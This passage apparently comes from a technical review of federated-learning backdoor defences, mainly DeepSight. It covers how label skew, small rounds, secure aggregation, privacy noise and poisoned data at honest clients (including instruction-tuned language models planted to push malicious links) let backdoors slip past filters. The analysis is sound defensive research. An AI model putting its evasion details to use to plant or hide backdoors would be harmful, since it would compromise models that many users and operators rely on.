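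Suppose the global model gives a photo of a cat probabilities of 0.80 for "cat", 0.10 for "dog" and 0.10 for "truck". An honest client with mostly truck photos returns a model that outputs (0.50, 0.10, 0.40). A malicious client with the target label "truck" returns one that outputs (0.65, 0.10, 0.25). The ratio of the client's probability for "truck" to the global model's is 4 for the honest client and 2.5 for the malicious one. The loss on the correct label rises by 0.47 for the honest client and by 0.21 for the malicious one. A server that screened for unusual ratios or losses would therefore reject the honest client first.

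This is the same ambiguity that the restaurant reviewer creates for the division difference, but measured on real data in related methods. DeepSight's count of threshold exceedings would not resolve it in the example, because the count would be low for both clients.

The output layer has the same problem, because it reflects a client's label shares as well as any backdoor. FL-Defender, another of the nine methods, compares clients by their updates to this layer. When Ye and colleagues plotted its measurements, malicious and honest clients were clearly separate if labels were evenly distributed, if images were noisy or if clients had different amounts of data, but hard to tell apart under label skew. On the loan records, where the states had similar label shares, only FL-Defender and FoolsGold passed, and both use the output layer. Two of DeepSight's three grouping measures, the angles and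 the update energies, also come from this layer. They would probably work best when clients have similar data, but grouping clients by their data is least necessary then.

FLShield uses only the final layer's output, yet it did better than CrowdGuard, which uses every layer. Ye and colleagues explain that the early layers of an image network detect general features that a backdoor hardly affects. A server that can obtain suitable inputs may therefore lose little by using only output probabilities.

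With enough skew, malicious clients can look more trustworthy than honest ones. This happened on two of the measures in the test where each honest client had a single label. Each honest client pulled the global model towards a different label, while the malicious clients shared the same kind of data and pulled it in a consistent direction, so the malicious clients' updates were easier to predict and their losses were lower.

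Ye and colleagues also looked for the point at which skew defeats a defence. On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working when $\alpha$ fell below 0.4. On CINIC-10, FLShield had no such point because it failed even with evenly distributed labels. They conclude that some such limit always exists, and they are pessimistic about detecting malicious clients before averaging, partly because a single missed update can plant the backdoor in the model that all clients receive in the next round, which makes later attacks harder to detect. For label-skewed data, they suggest letting clients keep partly personal models. DeepSight does something similar by sending each group its own average in the last round, but until then an undetected attacker affects all clients.

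Attack success generally fell as Ye and colleagues raised the poisoned-data rate from 10% to 50%, because the defences found the malicious clients more easily. With two labels per client, FoolsGold failed completely at a rate of 20% but stopped the attack at 40%. Longer malicious training had a similar effect: FLAME failed when attackers made one pass over their data and succeeded when they made three or more. A defence tested only against heavy poisoning can therefore look much stronger than it is. In the DeepSight paper's own tests, DeepSight's filter also missed more attackers at low rates.

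### Why published results conflict

Dou and colleagues' results for DeepSight look far better than BackFed's. They used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. They measured detection accuracy as the share of clients that the server classifies correctly. DeepSight scored 88% on CIFAR-10, but a server that flagged nobody would score 70%.

Their table also lists false alarms and missed attackers, but the two columns seem to be swapped. For the split trigger, the table lists a false-alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 17%. With 70 honest and 30 malicious clients, those rates would give an accuracy of 0.95, but the reported accuracy is 0.88. Swapping the columns gives the reported value, $1 - 0.7 \times 0.17 = 0.88$, and also makes their MNIST results consistent. DeepSight must therefore have caught all the attackers in the split-trigger test and wrongly excluded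 17% of honest clients.

The table below compares the filter's CIFAR-10 results from three sets of experiments. The figure for honest clients in BackFed is calculated from precision and recall.

| Experiment | Clients per round | Malicious clients overall | Attackers excluded | Honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 100 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Dao and colleagues, fixed patch | 10 | 10% | 10% | about 25% |
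| Dou and colleagues, scaled updates | 100 | 30% | 88% | 12% |
| Dou and colleagues, split trigger | 100 | 30% | 100% | 17% |

The BackFed result converts to an accuracy of about 65% on Dou and colleagues' measure in rounds with attackers. A detector that flagged no clients would have scored 85% in those rounds.

Part of the difference may come from how the experimenters divided the photos. Dou and colleagues sorted their clients into ten groups, one for each class. A photo had a 50% chance of going to its own class's group and otherwise went to one of the other nine. Half of each client's data therefore came from a single class, and about nine other clients had the same mix. DeepSight's grouping was designed for data like these. In BackFed, every client had its own mix of labels, and only ten clients took part at a time.

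The division of the data doesn't explain everything, however. If half of every honest client's data belongs to one class, honest clients should have few threshold exceedings, and the server should have trouble flagging attackers. Rieger and colleagues found that the server flagged nobody when every client's data had a single label. Dou and colleagues don't explain which part of DeepSight identified the attackers.

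Their figures also call for caution because the accuracies for the median version of SafeFL are higher than its published rule should allow. With no attack, DeepSight scored 100% on CIFAR-10, so it raised no false alarms, compared with 25.6% in BackFed.

Results for FLAME conflict just as much, so the problem isn't specific to DeepSight. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$, Ye and colleagues found that FLAME caught most attackers and stopped the attack. Dao and colleagues used the same dataset, $\alpha$ and type of network, but found that FLAME caught 35.6% of attackers when the attack used a split trigger. The attack succeeded 49.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% without a defence. *MARS* tested FLAME against an attack designed to get past filters. FLAME's overall defence score was 86% with nearly even labels but around 30% when labels were skewed.

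Two papers can test the same attack under quite different threats. The number of attackers in a round probably matters here. Ye and colleagues had an average of 7.5 malicious clients among 25, while Dao and colleagues had 1 among 10. Timing also matters, and the inventors of the split trigger assumed that all its attackers take part in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues drew the attackers at random, the pieces of the trigger arrived at different times and the attack became weaker than an ordinary one with the same number of trigger pixels. When they put the attackers in the same rounds, as in the original test, the attack became stronger and lasted longer.

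Some conflicts come from mistakes in code. Dao and colleagues found several errors in the official code of attacks, including the faulty distance function in 3DFed's version of DeepSight. With wrong distances, the server can group attackers with honest clients even when all three measures separated them correctly. Anyone who copies both the attack and the defence from that code will wrongly credit the attack with a success caused by the bug.

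An implementation can also follow the paper and still give poor results, because the paper doesn't specify the minimum group size. By default, the standard HDBSCAN library sets it to five and does not return one group containing every client. In a round of ten clients, it can then find only two groups of five or no groups. With one or two attackers, it will usually label all ten clients as ungrouped.

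The result depends on how the implementation handles ungrouped clients. If each one forms its own group, the server judges every client by its own count, and the division differences have no effect. If they all form one group, the server accepts or rejects all ten together. It would then accept a lone flagged attacker, since one in ten is less than a third, but four honest clients flagged for skewed labels would be enough to make it reject the whole round.

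It is unclear whether this happened in BackFed. Dao and colleagues warn that their code may contain errors, and mention that the minimum group size setting can distort the results of defences such as FLAME. A fair test of DeepSight on small rounds would have to report this setting and show which clients were grouped together.

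## What the server must be able to see and trust

To calculate division differences, the server has to run every client's model, so it must receive each one in readable form. Many federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any single update.

### Secure aggregation hides what the server needs

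In one common version, clients add random numbers to their updates that cancel out in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send the values 2, 3 and 10. A and B agree on the random number 40, A and C on 7, and B and C on 25. In each pair, one client adds the number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 2 + 40 + 7 = 49.
- B sends 3 − 40 + 25 = −12.
- C sends 10 − 7 − 25 = −22.

The server gets the correct total, 15, but can't work out the three original values, because three clients with a value of 5 each would give the same total. Real clients mask every entry of their updates this way.

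The server can then still compare the new global model with the old one, but that gives only one set of ratios for the whole round. Ten attackers among 100 clients would have only a tenth of their usual effect on those ratios, and the server couldn't tell which clients caused the change. DeepSight's other steps fail too, because the server can't measure the length of a client's update or inspect its output layer. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues point out that BaFFLe avoids the conflict because it checks only finished averages.

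Rieger and colleagues leave combining DeepSight with secure aggregation to future work. They argue that DeepSight is as private as ordinary federated averaging, because it also mixes the clients' contributions before sending out a model. This is mostly true of what other clients can learn, except in the last round, when each group receives its own average. In a group of two, each client could subtract its own update from the average and recover most of the other's. The argument also doesn't cover what the server learns.

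### What the server learns about clients

The server can estimate a client's label shares from its update, so secure aggregation protects this information as well as the exact training samples. DeepSight relies on the same leak. In a keyboard model, a client's division differences show which words a person has been typing more often than the global model predicts, and these could include the name of a medicine or a small town.

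If the operator knows what one member of a group writes about, it can also guess what the others write about. It could add its own client, train it on messages about a particular illness, and see who ends up in the same group.

A server that receives readable updates could do all this without DeepSight. The defence limits privacy because the operator can't switch to secure aggregation without giving up the filter.

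*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a server that plants a backdoor itself. In its tests, even with secure aggregation, the server could extract enough information about the clients' data from the summed gradients to carry out the attack. Secure aggregation also does not stop a server from altering the finished model. DeepSight's threat model excludes such a server.

### Running the comparison in trusted hardware

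The server can filter clients' models while keeping them private by running the comparison inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor, which CrowdGuard also uses. Before sending a model, a client asks for attestation, cryptographic proof that the sealed area is running the agreed program. The program can then decrypt the models, filter them and release only the average.

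DeepSight should be easier to run this way than CrowdGuard. Its inputs are random numbers rather than clients' private data, so only the server needs the hardware. A phone would just have to check the attestation.

Nobody appears to have timed division differences in trusted hardware, but CrowdGuard's measurements allow a rough estimate. CrowdGuard reports the time taken to run 20 image-recognition models on 2,560 photos each. DeepSight computes division differences with three seeds, which requires 60,000 inputs per model, about 23 times as many. The last column of the table multiplies the measured time by that factor.

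| Where the models run | Measured time to run the models | Whole CrowdGuard check | Estimate for 60,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed area (Intel SGX) | 19.7 s | 29.5 s | 7.7 minutes |
| Ordinary processor | 10.5 s | 18.1 s | 4.1 minutes |
| Graphics card | 4.8 s | 12.8 s | 1.9 minutes |

The estimate for a graphics card is close to DeepSight's timing on photos, which works out to 2.1 minutes for 20 clients. The sealed area is about half as fast as an ordinary processor and about a quarter as fast as a graphics card. If word prediction also slowed fourfold, the 5.7 minutes for 100 clients would become about 23. That may be acceptable if a round already takes hours. Some newer graphics cards have their own sealed areas, which could remove much of the delay.

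Memory shouldn't be a serious obstacle. The global model's probabilities for 20,000 inputs and 50,000 words take up about 4 gigabytes, and the CrowdGuard test machine had 128 gigabytes of protected memory. The program could also process the inputs in batches and keep only running totals.

The operator and the clients still have to trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted data from sealed areas through side channels, such as patterns in how a program uses memory. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues note that these attacks leak less than 100 bytes per second. At that rate, copying an image recogniser with 9 million parameters would take at least 100 hours. But an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and an attacker who obtained it could read the models as clients send them. The paper describes this risk, points to existing countermeasures and assumes that the hardware is secure.

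### Computing on hidden models

Cryptography can also keep the models hidden without special hardware. In secure multi-party computation, each client splits its model into random-looking shares and sends them to two or more servers. The servers jointly calculate with the shares, and none of them can see the model unless they collude. Homomorphic encryption instead lets a single server calculate on encrypted numbers.

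Adding secret-shared numbers or multiplying them by publicly known values takes little work. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and functions such as softmax require many such multiplications. The division in the division difference is one of the easier parts because the servers know the global model and the random inputs, so they can calculate $1/f(s_m; G_t)_i$ openly and multiply the hidden probability by it. Most of the work is in running the hidden local model to get that probability.

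Word prediction requires a lot of this computation. The last hidden layer has 200 features and the output layer about 50,000 words, so running the model on one input takes 10 million multiplications in the output layer alone. With 100 clients and 60,000 inputs each, the total is 60 trillion multiplications of hidden numbers. The angles between bias updates would take about 250 million, or 240,000 times fewer, because the servers only multiply each pair of clients' bias updates entry by entry. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues say multi-party computation adds significant overhead for both clients and servers, but they give no measurements. An operator who used multi-party computation would have good reason to drop the division differences and keep the measures that need less computation.

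The servers would also have to cluster the values while they are hidden. Revealing the division differences first would save time, but it would expose the information about labels that the cryptography was meant to protect.

### Noise added for privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one sample or client, usually by limiting the size of each contribution and then adding random noise. This doesn't affect the division differences if the server filters the clients' models before adding noise to their average, but if clients add noise before sending their models, the server compares noisy models.

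Extra probe inputs don't help much against this noise because it is in the model's parameters. Noise in an output bias, for example, shifts that class's score by the same amount on all 20,000 inputs. Suppose the noise shifts each raw score by about 0.1, which changes each probability by about 10%. Two clients with identical data would then be about 0.45 apart in a ten-class model. In a model with 50,000 classes, one for each word, they would be about 31.7 apart, because the small differences add up. If the two clients' true ratios also differed by 2 for each of 30 words, the distance would rise only to 33.5. Every client would seem about equally far from every other, and HDBSCAN would have trouble finding any groups.

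Rieger and colleagues state that client-level differential privacy has no effect on DeepSight, based on proofs about scaling and tests of noisy models. The proofs cover only the limit on an update's size and don't apply to division differences. In the noise experiment they describe, attackers added noise to their own models, but under differential privacy honest clients would add it too. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, including DeepSight, and found that privacy noise generally hides the statistical signs of poisoning that such defences look for, although it also weakens the backdoor.

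A suitable amount of noise is hard to choose. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues note in the CrowdGuard paper that too little noise fails to protect privacy, while too much distorts the models' predictions and any analysis based on them.

### An honest majority in every round

Even a server that can read every model has to trust most of the clients. DeepSight uses medians to decide which clients to flag and how far to clip their updates, so honest clients must outnumber attackers in each round. If the server draws only some of the clients each round, attackers can outnumber honest clients in that round even when most clients overall are honest.

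Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random. The chance of drawing exactly $k$ malicious clients is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{70}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}.$$

The chance that a round has exactly five malicious clients is 9.96%, compared with 3.15% for six, 0.64% for seven and 0.09% for eight or more. The chance of at least five is therefore 13.8%, so on average about 14 in 100 rounds will lack an honest majority.

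| Malicious clients among 100 | Five or more in a round of 10 | Six or more in a round of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| 40 | 36.1% | 15.4% |

Five attackers among ten clients are enough to break the clipping limit, because the limit is the median update length, which is the average of the fifth and sixth values. If five honest updates have lengths of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 and five malicious ones each have a length of 100, the median is (6 + 100)/2 = 53. The server would then allow updates almost nine times as long as the longest honest one. With four attackers sending such long updates, the fifth and sixth values would both come from honest clients.

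Flagging is a little more robust. Suppose honest clients in a ten-class model have 10 threshold exceedings each and attackers have 1. If five of ten clients are attackers, the median is 5.5 and the cut-off is half that, 2.75, so the server still flags the attackers. With six attackers, the median falls to 1 and the cut-off to 0.5, so the server flags nobody.

Larger rounds reduce the risk. If the server draws 20 of the 100 clients, the chance that at least half are malicious falls from 13.8% to 3.1%. These figures assume a random draw, but an attacker whose devices are always online may take part more often than honest users who switch their phones off.

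Rieger and colleagues don't discuss the sampling problem. The CrowdGuard paper assumes that most clients are honest, both in each round and in the whole system. It also uses the same formula to estimate the risk when a server picks only some clients as validators.

### Training without a server

In decentralized learning, each participant, or node, exchanges models only with a few neighbours, so most nodes in each neighbourhood must be honest. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, trained 16 nodes on CIFAR-10 with skewed labels and one attacker. The backdoor's average success rate exceeded 60% on the honest nodes' models and 80% on those of the attacker's direct neighbours.

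A node with four neighbours has only five models to compare, including its own, which is too few for useful clusters or reliable medians.

The division difference has a more basic problem here, because there is no global model to divide by. Each node starts the round from its own average of its neighbours' models. A node receives its neighbour's trained model but not the model the neighbour started from. If it divided by its own starting model instead, the ratios would mix the effect of the neighbour's training with differences between the two starting models.

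Biswas and colleagues propose a method called ARGUS, which doesn't need a shared starting model:

1. A node uses a few of its own images to search each received model for a small pattern that makes the model choose a particular label.
2. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a similar pattern.
3. It rejects the model if enough of them did.

The second step deals with false alarms caused by label skew, where different nodes tend to find different, random-looking patterns, whereas with a real trigger they should find roughly the same one. In tests on three image datasets, the method reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7%. It requires each node to have a minimum number of honest neighbours, and it is designed for triggers that cover a small patch of an image, so it would not suit a text trigger such as "pasta from astoria tastes".

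### Poisoned data at honest clients

A backdoor can also enter the model without any malicious clients. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that jointly train a language model to follow instructions, using data collected from users or bought from outside suppliers. An attacker plants poisoned examples in this data, and well-meaning organisations train on them. The backdoor makes the model tell users to click on a malicious link.

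In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, each of the 25 clients had 10% poisoned data. Defences that look for malicious clients mostly failed. FreqFed, for example, left attack success above 93% in 13 of 16 set-ups. The tests did not include DeepSight, but it would probably fail too. If every client has the same share of poison, the clients' ratios all shift in the same way and their counts of threshold exceedings fall together. The server would then find no unusual group, and no client's count would be below half the median.

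Clipping and averaging wouldn't help much either. Averaging weakens a backdoor when most updates are clean, but here every update contains it. Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's data was poisoned, far below the 20% that Rieger and colleagues estimate an attacker needs under clipping.

If the poison is spread unevenly across clients, DeepSight might flag the worst-affected ones. But rejecting a client with 40% poisoned data also throws away the other 60%, so ProtegoFed removes individual samples instead. Each client calculates how every sample would change a small part of the model, groups the samples by these changes, and sends the centre of its largest group to the server. The server combines the centres into a common reference point, which helps each client decide which group of samples to keep. In the main tests, this found 92–100%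 of poisoned samples and reduced attack success to zero. ProtegoFed relies on clients to follow the procedure honestly, so it would need to be combined with another defence if some were malicious.

### Models that write whole answers

The division difference is also harder to define for language models like these, because they produce a new list of probabilities for every word, or part of a word, they write, whereas a classifier produces one list per input. Rieger and colleagues tested next-word prediction, the closest case, but it involves only one position.

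The server would have to decide which positions to compare. The first word of a planted sentence might become more probable in general, but later words mainly become more probable after the words that precede them in that sentence. Random text almost never contains those words in the right order. The target words are also a smaller part of the training data than in the keyboard attack, where half of all labels came from the poisoned sentence. If 10% of a client's answers contain a planted 10-word sentence and the average answer has 200 words, the sentence accounts for 0.5% of the labels.

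Comparing every position would also produce far more ratios. With 50,000 possible words and 60,000 inputs, one position gives 3 billion per client, and 100 positions give 300 billion.

Federated training of large language models usually uses LoRA, which trains small added modules and leaves the original parameters fixed. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 70 billion parameters this way. Because the output layer doesn't change, only the division differences would still carry information, as in the attack that froze this layer. The server could calculate them by adding each client's modules to the original model and running it, but without a count of threshold exceedings it would have no rule for deciding which groups to reject.
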